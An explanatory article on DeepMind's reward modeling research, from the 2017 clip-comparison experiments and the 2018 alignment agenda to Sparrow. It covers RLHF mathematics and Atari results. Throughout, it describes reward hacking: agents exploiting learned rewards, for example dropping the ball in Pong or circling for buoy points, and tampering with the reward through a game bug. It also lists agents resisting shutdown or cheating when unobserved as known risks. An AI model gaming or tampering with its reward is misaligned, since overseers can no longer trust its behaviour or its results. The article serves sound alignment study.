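# DeepMind's Reward Modeling Research, from the 2018 Agenda to Sparrow

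## What reward modeling is and who worked on it

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system on human judgement when nobody can write a program that defines good behaviour. People give feedback on examples of the system's behaviour, most often by choosing the better of two. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback. The system then learns by trial and error to do more of what the reward model scores highly. When the feedback consists of choices, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known in late 2022 through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

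DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, worked on reward modeling from 2017, first in video games and later in language models that answer questions and hold conversations. Its researchers hoped the method would solve the agent alignment problem, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as the problem of how to build agents that do what their users intend.

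### Reinforcement learning without a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The reward function determines the rewards, and training adjusts the policy to maximize their total. Many algorithms give later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones.

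Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and can turn the heater on or off. Its reward function gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and zero otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts it settles on something like "on below 70, off above", because that scores the most points. The programmer only had to write the reward function, which here fits on one line, and didn't have to work out the switching rule.

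Games are nearly as convenient, since an Atari game has a score and a game of Go ends with a winner. Most tasks that people want to give to a machine have no such built-in measure of success. Leike and colleagues mention ordering food, answering emails, software engineering and running a business. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward function would have to compute from the robot's sensor readings how well it is doing the task, and it is not clear how anyone would write such a function. A programmer can try a rough substitute, but the agent often learns to satisfy the substitute without doing what the person wanted.

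Text has the same problem. BLEU, an automatic measure common in translation research, scores a translation by how much it overlaps with a reference version. Leike and colleagues say it produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. Helpful conversation lacks even an automatic measure of this kind. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, that "there is no program that computes the system's objective".

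People can train an agent more directly than through a reward model, but each method has a drawback. A person can demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, but this fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, for instance when it involves controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike ours. A person can also score all of the agent's behaviour themselves, but modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues rule this out as taking too much human time. A reward model reduces the labour because people judge only a small sample of the agent's behaviour (under 1 per cent in the 2017 experiments) and the model scores the rest.

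### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a piece of behaviour, such as a clip from a game or an answer to a question, and returns a number. For text, developers usually add a small layer to the end of an existing language model to turn its internal representation of the answer into a single score. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, so they only asked raters to pick the better of two clips.

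To get from choices to scores they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives A the score rA and B the score rB, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Suppose that answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by 10.11 is 0.73. The reward model's prediction is that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

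Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), which depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would therefore also give 73 per cent. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 and a gap of 3 gives 95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

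Some limits of reward models follow from this formula. The scores have no natural zero, so a score of 2 means only that people would probably prefer the answer to one that scores 1, not that the answer is good. The formula puts all answers on one scale, so no set of scores can reproduce the choices of raters who, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also does not distinguish raters who all waver from a group in which about a quarter firmly disagree with the rest, since either could produce a prediction of 73 per cent. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

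Training fits the scores to a collection of recorded choices. For each one, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training changes the reward model in small steps that lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. The size of the push equals the probability the model had given to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B, so comparisons that the model already predicts well hardly change it.

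Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice in each direction and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. The unadjusted formula approaches certainty as the gap grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, so they also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random. This correction lowers the 73 per cent in the example to 71 and keeps the probability from exceeding 95 per cent, however large the gap. In their experiments, a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its individual steps. With language models, the reward model normally gives one score to the whole answer.

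### Four uses of human judgement

Developers of language models can use human judgements in several ways, and most systems of 2022 combined more than one. All of these methods start with a language model that has already learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Here the language model is the policy, and its actions are the words it writes.

The simplest way to use human feedback is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. People write or approve examples, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar text, word by word. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) began training GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system, this way in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, using answers that raters had marked as good. Imitation takes far fewer resources than reinforcement learning, but the model sees only what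 to copy and gets no signal about which of its own answers to avoid.

Another approach is to leave the way a model writes unchanged and check its output with a classifier, a model that predicts a label. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that does this. Paid crowdworkers judged replies one at a time, marking whether each was sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and the model learned to predict their labels. LaMDA drafts several replies to a message and drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum in which sensibleness counts three times as much as specificity or interestingness, and shows the user the top one. Google also used the classifiers to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, then fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

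In reranking with a preference model, the system again drafts several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, but the score now comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. A LaMDA classifier estimates whether a reply has a property that its designers named in advance, whereas a preference model estimates which answer people would pick, for whatever reason, so it can capture qualities that nobody thought to list. It can also learn to reward qualities that nobody wanted. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite's answers with human ones, they noticed that raters often chose based on an answer's structure rather than its content. With any kind of reranking, the system must also write many answers to show one, and it can never show anything better than its best draft.

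Reinforcement learning against a reward model changes the policy itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer to each question. Glaese and colleagues note that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but adds none when the system answers, while reranking takes a lot of compute every time someone uses the system. Developers can combine the two methods, and Sparrow uses both.

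The danger is that a policy under this kind of training will find whatever errors the reward model contains. A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those people have judged, and an answer far outside that range may get a high score by accident. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects more reward than they intended by exploiting such an error. Reranking puts less pressure on the reward model, since it can only select from the few answers that the policy happened to write. The common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, so that training maximises the average of

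r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next word have drifted from those of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly the training penalizes this drift. DeepMind trained both GopherCite and Sparrow with a penalty of this type. Without one, the policy can end up giving the same high-scoring answer over and over.

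Only one of the four methods, reinforcement learning against a reward model, is reward modeling as DeepMind proposed it in 2018. LaMDA used imitation and classifiers instead.

### The organisations before 2023

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and Hassabis stayed on as chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). By 2017 DeepMind had a technical AI safety team, which Leike, Martic and Legg mention in *Learning through human feedback* (2017), their announcement of the first experiments.

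Google had another large AI group in the United States, the Brain team, which was part of its Google Research division. Brain and DeepMind had the same owner but worked separately, and The Next Web describes them as two camps with an internal rivalry. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google combined them in April 2023. The LaMDA paper therefore carries Google's name, while the GopherCite and Sparrow papers carry DeepMind's, although all three appeared in the same year.

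OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded in 2015, competed with both and was for a time DeepMind's partner in safety research. Three of its researchers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown) wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Lambert traces the basic idea to TAMER, an earlier system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another and a reward model learned from the scores. Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their contribution, since they made the approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

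Leike, Martic and Legg later wrote the 2018 proposal with three others. None of the six appears as an author on the GopherCite or Sparrow papers. Eight of GopherCite's eleven authors also worked on Sparrow. Both teams adopted a method that other researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had developed for games, and used it for language systems.

The cases, in order of date:

- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind train game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips.
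- November 2018: DeepMind researchers propose reward modeling as a research direction for aligning agents.
- 2018 to 2020: DeepMind continues the experiments in games and other simulated worlds.
- January 2022: Google publishes the LaMDA paper.
- March 2022: DeepMind presents GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations.
- September 2022: DeepMind presents Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained on preferences and written rules.
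- March 2023: Google opens its chatbot Bard to the public, at first with a version of LaMDA behind it.
- December 2023: Google DeepMind releases the first Gemini models, with RLHF as part of their training.

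## The 2018 research direction: learning what people want from their feedback

In November 2018, about a year and a half after the first experiments with video clips, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a general way to align agents. Their paper sets out the problem, the assumptions under which reward modeling would solve it, the difficulties they expected and some ideas for dealing with them. It contains no new experiments. They warned that success "is not guaranteed" even if the proposed research is carried out. The research was meant to show whether reward modeling could work for much more capable agents.

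### The problem and the proposed split

Building agents that do what their users intend is hard partly because users sometimes want surprising behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compared two cases. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that no human would have made. The move, now known as Move 37, turned the game in its favour. A boat-racing agent at OpenAI earned points for passing over buoys along the course. It found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there, collecting points without finishing the race. A ban on strange behaviour would have ruled out both, even though AlphaGo achieved the goal of its task and the boat did not.

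Formally, Leike and colleagues take ordinary reinforcement learning and replace the reward function with a channel through which the user tells the agent what they want. They deliberately leave the form of this feedback open, so it could be demonstrations, scores, comparisons or something else. A solution is a policy whose behaviour matches the user's intentions. The right behaviour therefore depends on the user as well as the environment, since two people with the same inbox may want different replies sent.

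Safety researchers had already described many ways an agent's incentives can go wrong. An agent might resist being switched off, cause damage unrelated to its task, cheat when nobody is watching, escape the limits on its operation, or create other agents to help it. Leike and colleagues wanted to solve this class of problems at once. If the reward function captures what the user wants, it will also penalize these behaviors.

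In reward modeling, the reward model learns what to achieve while a separate policy learns how to achieve it. This spares the user the hard problem of credit assignment, which is working out which actions led to an outcome. Someone teaching a machine Go move by move has to know which of many moves lost a game. With reward modeling, the user judges only the outcome, and the learning algorithm handles credit assignment. Developers can also check the reward model separately from the policy and switch to a better learning algorithm when one appears.

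Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, thought it an open question whether this split is desirable. He granted the practical advantages and added that reward functions often take less human labour to learn than behaviour does. But he doubted that learned rewards would carry over to new situations better than learned behaviour, because rewards inferred by deep networks often fail to carry over. He also objected that the design "locks in" reward functions, which people find unintuitive, as the way to specify behaviour. If agents could work with natural language, he suspected he would not want the language translated into a reward function first. The DeepMind researchers proposed a reward function that takes natural-language instructions as input, which is almost exactly that kind of translation. His objection that reward functions are unintuitive applies less to the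 people giving feedback, who compare outcomes and never see a reward function, than to developers, who have to make sense of the scores.

Leike and colleagues set three requirements for any solution:

- It should be scalable, meaning that it keeps working as agents become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
- It should be economical. If aligned agents cost more or perform worse than others, developers have a reason to build the others.
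- It should be pragmatic. Physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces, yet they understand enough to send people to the moon, and in the same way the authors wanted a method that is good enough in practice.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" treats alignment as "good enough" if we can be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. That seems a low bar for an agent with much more power to do harm than its predecessor. The paper itself notes that the degree of misalignment that can be tolerated depends on the agent's level of performance.

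### Can a model learn what people intend?

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue that most humans manage to work out what others want, so it cannot be that hard. Neural networks had also learned other concepts that resist exact definition, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that tiny deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network and that networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data. They consider these weaknesses relevant but compatible with the assumption.

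The comparison with cats and dogs leaves out that an agent in training searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, while a cat classifier does not normally face an opponent searching for pictures it gets wrong. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on how hard the agent searches. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a checker must be right, take few resources to run, and be robust against a generator trained to fool it, and that human raters and reward models all stop being robust when the generator is optimized hard enough against them. Its main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the reward model's score kept rising during training while the true quality peaked and then fell.

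A simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* shows a milder effect. An imperfect checker, whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, chose among 4,096 candidates and achieved 50.2 per cent of the improvement that a perfect checker would have delivered. When errors are scattered this evenly, more searching still produces better answers. A decline like the one in the 2023 experiment requires large errors in places that the agent can reach.

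Leike and colleagues offer a short proof that a suitable reward function at least exists. An agent's history is the full record of what it has seen and done, and H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all the problems above. If H is not empty, we can define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if its history so far is in H, and gives it nothing otherwise. The best policy under this reward function keeps the agent inside H, provided that some policy can do so whatever chance events occur in the environment. The proof is a reply to the objection that rewards are too crude to describe aligned behaviour.

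The proof does not show that anyone can find the reward function, because it takes H as given, and H already contains the answer to every question about what the user wants. Similarly, there is a program that scores every possible email by how well it suits its sender, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone write it. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" lists what else has to hold in practice. The reward model needs enough capacity to represent the function, and people must be able to supply enough feedback for it to learn. It also has to judge correctly in cases that nobody has rated, and the trained agent's behaviour has to end up close enough to H.

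### Is judging easier than doing?

Assumption 2 is that for many tasks people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said he could tell from a video whether an agent was doing a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that people can't do themselves. People can also start with simple tasks and use the resulting agents to help them judge harder ones, which is called recursive reward modeling.

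A precise example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network of points that visits each point exactly once. Twenty points allow about 60 quadrillion round trips, and in the worst case the time known methods need to find a valid one grows exponentially with the number of points. Checking a proposed trip means looking at only 20 connections. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems of this type, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 2. The support is loose because, even if the belief is correct, it shows only that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Running a business may not be one of them, and a person judging a business plan has no test as conclusive as checking a list of connections.

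*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* acknowledges that judging can be as hard as doing when a task has very few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no question. For example, if an agent has to report whether a large program contains a security flaw, its answer is one word, but the user would have to search the program to judge it. The paper suggests asking for an explanation as well, since people can usually evaluate an explanation more easily than they can produce one.

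The repair works well if the agent says the program has a flaw and points to the faulty line. If the agent says there is no flaw, it has no line to point to, and a full argument that the program is safe may take as long to check as the program itself. Hamiltonian cycles have the same asymmetry. Showing the cycle proves that a graph has one, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a graph has none.

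An explanation can also convince people without being correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that evaluators usually have prior beliefs about a question and may defer too readily to a system they think knows more than they do. It describes a "dependency trap" in which people want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgement to be confident in the help. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike gave moral philosophy as a task that might not suit the approach. People can judge whether a book on ethics is new or interesting, but Leike did not know how anyone would judge whether it had changed their values in the right direction.

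Language models usually turn out better when developers first train a reward model on people's choices than when they train the language model on those choices directly, even though passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods lead to the same policy under idealized conditions, then tested possible reasons for the difference using language models that learned to write summaries. The explanation with the most support was close to Assumption 2. Where checking is easier than writing, a network can learn a fairly simple checker from the data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best according to simple checkers.

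Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, complicate this account. They compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score an answer by how likely the language model itself is to write it. Implicit reward models often do worse on unfamiliar answers, and some researchers suspected this was because they must also learn to write good answers. Razin and colleagues trained both types to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, using a language model with a billion parameters. On new examples, the implicit model picked out the valid cycle 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 for the ordinary one, but it could not produce a single valid cycle itself, so the suspected explanation fails. They attribute implicit models' weakness on unfamiliar answers to a heavier reliance on an answer's exact words.

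The experiment clearly shows a network judging far better than it performs. It also weakens one argument for why separate reward models have an advantage. However, neither study measures whether people find judging easier than performing, which is the claim in Assumption 2.

Some tasks are so easy to judge that a program can do it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes training that needs no reward model because a program can test code or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. Reward modeling is still needed for tasks that no program can check. The 2018 paper was about these tasks, which are also the ones where it is hardest to find out whether the human judges are right.

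### Five challenges and ten approaches

Leike and colleagues expected five main challenges on the way to harder tasks, any of which could stop the approach from scaling.

One challenge is the amount of feedback needed. With unlimited data, a reward model could be a lookup table, but human labels cost money. The 2018 agenda estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million, based on 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film, and pay of $10 an hour. It suggested that agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need far less feedback than agents starting from nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still lists the cost of human labels as a weakness of RLHF.

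The feedback may also come from the wrong distribution, with people judging situations unlike those the agent later meets. A reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never encountered, so that the agent learns to seek the good ones and avoid the bad ones. Many common neural networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, so the estimated reward goes towards plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. Such an error is worse in the reward model than in the policy, because further training can sometimes fix a policy if the reward model is still sound.

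Reward hacking takes two forms. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model. In the Atari game Hero, for example, an agent earned reward for shots that only looked as if they would hit a spider. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" calls such examples somewhat contrived and treats gaming as the greater concern. A better reward model would fix gaming in principle, but the paper describes whether this can work in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware, because a better reward model does not stop it.

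Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, so the agent has to learn to avoid them without first causing them. Researchers can restart a simulation after a disaster, but a cooking robot must not learn about poisonous ingredients by serving them, and a personal assistant should never send certain emails.

The last challenge, the reward-result gap, arises when the agent behaves wrongly even though the reward model is right. For example, an agent might receive a reward only when it finds the way out of a large maze. This reward describes the task correctly, but an agent that never reaches the exit by chance learns nothing. One would measure the gap by inferring from the agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be pursuing, then comparing that with the reward model.

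The authors discuss ten approaches and match each to the challenges it might ease:

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People keep judging the agent's behaviour while it trains | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | People judge situations that the agent has not yet reached | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
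| Existing data | Models learn from the films and text that people have already made | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | People judge details, such as spelling, separately from larger features, such as plot | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | People give instructions and feedback in words | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts the results of possible actions and consults the reward model before it acts | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
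| Side-constraints | A learned model blocks dangerous actions outright | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Agents search for failures, and people add them to the feedback | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes; reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model indicates how unsure it is, so that the agent can ask for help or take fewer risks | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward-result gap |
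| Inductive bias | Developers choose network designs that generalize in suitable ways | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward-result gap |

Online feedback had the most direct supporting evidence. In earlier experiments, agents had learned to exploit reward models that no longer received new feedback. A person who keeps watching can notice the exploit and correct the reward, but online feedback is hard to sustain at scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that human labels are often offline, meaning that people judge a fixed set of outputs and the policy then trains without them.

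Several of the approaches ease one challenge but worsen another. Adversarial training uncovers failures, but people have to label them, and Leike and colleagues concede that this could require more feedback than is practical. They prefer blocking a dangerous action to punishing it, because an agent may accept a large penalty now for a larger reward later, but blocking requires someone to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Using an agent that plans ahead could help prevent tampering, because it judges every imagined future by its present reward model and so gains nothing from a future in which it has changed that model.

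### Grounds for trust

Even if the method succeeded, users would still wonder whether a particular agent is safe. Leike and colleagues wanted developers to be able to produce safety certificates, meaning evidence that would convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret set of tests. They suggested five ways to produce this evidence.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes five ways to establish trust in agents. Design choices can help, such as separating the reward model from the policy, or having an agent write out a plan for a person to approve before a second component carries it out. Developers can test agents on unseen data or have an attacker try to make them misbehave. Interpretability research tries to make a network's inner workings understandable. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. In 2018 it had reached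 networks of just over a million parameters, while the language model behind Sparrow, four years later, had 70 billion. If the property comes from a learned model, the proof is only as good as that model. The paper acknowledges that theoretical guarantees, the fifth way, hardly existed for deep networks.

### Why not imitation or inverse reinforcement learning?

An agent that copies well-behaved people closely enough should behave well too. Leike and colleagues considered imitation a strong alternative but doubted that it would stay competitive. Demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, whereas people without special skills can often give feedback. Much of what experts do happens in their heads and barely shows in their actions, for instance when they solve a problem by thinking of a similar one in another field. Imitators may also cope badly with new situations. Even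 a perfect imitator could improve on the people it copies only by being faster and more consistent. Leike and colleagues still thought imitation could be useful as a stepping stone.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers the reward function that the person seems to be following and trains the agent on that. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers can narrow the choice by assuming that people act rationally, but people often don't, and the problem can't be solved without some assumption about how they deviate from rationality. The method also assumes that people show what they want by doing it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so, which takes less effort than making coffee at eight for several days while the agent watches.

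Another alternative, used in TAMER, is to train an agent only on the immediate approval of each action. Such agents have no incentive to carry out long-term plans, which may make them safer. But the user then has to judge how each action will turn out, which brings back the credit assignment problem, and the agent is less able to find solutions that nobody thought of. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also discusses debate, in which two agents argue in front of a human judge, and describes it as promising but in need of more evidence.

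### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues consider only how to align one agent with one user. They set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences and when the agent should disobey. They write that these questions have "obvious importance", but claim that the method works with any ethical outlook or legal system, provided that people can supply enough feedback.

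These questions are hard to avoid in practice. A company that trains a language model collects judgements from many raters, and any method of combining them gives some people's preferences more weight than others'. Swamy and colleagues consider the Bradley-Terry model unreasonable for such pooled judgements, although training at scale requires pooling.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment research, raised a different problem in the discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. He first asked whether the paper proposed anything new, since Paul Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Christiano replied that the idea fitted his own general framework but that, as he understood it, the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. Wei Dai then argued that people judge sensibly only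 in a limited range of circumstances, and that a very capable agent might change its user's surroundings so much that the user's judgement would no longer work and their approval would mean little.

Leike agreed that this was "an obviously important problem" and said that DeepMind was thinking about it, but he considered it outside the scope of the paper, which focused on what he believed was the hardest technical aspect of alignment. Wei Dai disagreed with this scope and asked readers to imagine a user whose preferences are sensible in familiar situations and partly random in all others. An agent could faithfully follow these preferences in unfamiliar situations, produce something the user would never have wanted, and still count as aligned on a simple reading of the definition. Wei Dai was willing to defend a more modest project that first assumes a reliable user, because even that case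 is unsolved, but he wanted researchers to say clearly which problems would remain if they succeeded.

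## Experiments in games and simulated worlds, 2017 to 2020

Reward modeling is meant for tasks without a score, but DeepMind and OpenAI tested it in games, which have one. They hid the score from the agent, trained the agent on judgements of its play, and then checked how many points it had earned. This let them see failures that would be hard to notice in a task without a score.

### Teaching by comparing clips

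Christiano and colleagues ran the agent's play, the human judging and the reward model training at the same time. They used three reward models and averaged their scores. A program cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's play and sent a person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The person usually picked the better clip within three to five seconds.

The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers blacked out the on-screen game score. They also concealed when a game ended, because an agent can work out part of the goal if play stops when it dies.

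In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human choices between clips nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also tried a simulated rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its choices, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

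Atari games were harder. Agents trained with the simulated rater came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong but fell short of it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human choices, 5,500 per game, usually did about as well as those trained with the simulated rater or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns few points to learn from, but the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

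In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the failures more bluntly, writing that the system did not work at all in a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout. They also wrote that people had to review only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The share was higher for Atari, where the 5,500 pairs of clips, at 25 steps a clip, cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55 per cent.

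The researchers then taught behaviours for which no score exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. These cases are the closest to the method's purpose but the least well measured. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered videos as evidence of success.

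The scored experiments have a different weakness. The contractors who compared clips had instructions on what counts as good play. In Pong, for example, they were told to favour knocking the ball past the opponent. The results therefore show that a reward model can learn a goal from comparisons when somebody has already written that goal down for the raters, but they give less evidence that people can convey a goal nobody has put into words. Each result with human raters also comes from a single run.

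Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Single frames were much less useful than clips in the robotics tasks. Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing at random in some tasks. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, identical rallies.

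By this point, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 human comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Cutting the number of comparisons further would have saved little money in games, though harder tasks take longer to judge.

### Adding demonstrations

Human comparisons of an agent's behavior help only if the agent sometimes does something worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a beginner can play for a long time without scoring, and a rater comparing two clips of aimless wandering has no reason to prefer either. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by first training the agent on demonstrations of how to play.

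An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first imitated the recordings. It then learned from comparisons as in the 2017 experiments, training for 100,000 steps between batches of comparisons. A full run repeated this cycle 500 times and used 6,800 comparisons. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In some runs the researchers also generated comparisons automatically, by assuming that any clip of the tester was better than any clip of the agent's early play.

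Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons did better than one with the full number and no demonstrations. In Enduro, where the tester played rather poorly, the agent did better without demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents' play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but if the comparison is with the tester, that is a low standard in Pong, where the tester lost by an average of eight points.

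The paper estimates that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At the paper's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the full 6,800 take about nine hours. The recorded demonstrations are shorter, from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The estimate is based mainly on simulated raters, which the researchers used for most runs.

Training with real raters worked less well than training with simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. To find out why, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward the model predicted for stretches of play against the points the game gave. If the model is well aligned, the dots fall on a straight line. With human raters, the dots fell close to a straight line in Enduro, Hero and Q\*bert, but far from one in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Leike and colleagues,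 who reprinted the plots in the 2018 agenda, count Beamrider among the well-aligned games and Private Eye among the poorly aligned ones.

Some of the mismatch came from what the raters chose to reward. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished dying, which costs no points in the game, and the agent became passive. Punishing death was not necessarily a mistake, since the game's score is only one idea of good play, but nobody wanted an agent that drops the ball on purpose. The raters also made plain errors in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

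Comparisons are also part of the problem, because a person who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10. The size of the difference is lost unless other comparisons fill in the steps between. This is one reason for the poor result in the submarine game Seaquest, where rescuing divers is worth far more than shooting. The agent scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true score.

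### What happens when the feedback stops

The same paper contains the clearest early demonstration of reward hacking against a learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it so that it received no more feedback, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the original had to learn from a half-trained reward model at first. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The reward that the model predicted climbed steeply during training while the real score collapsed.

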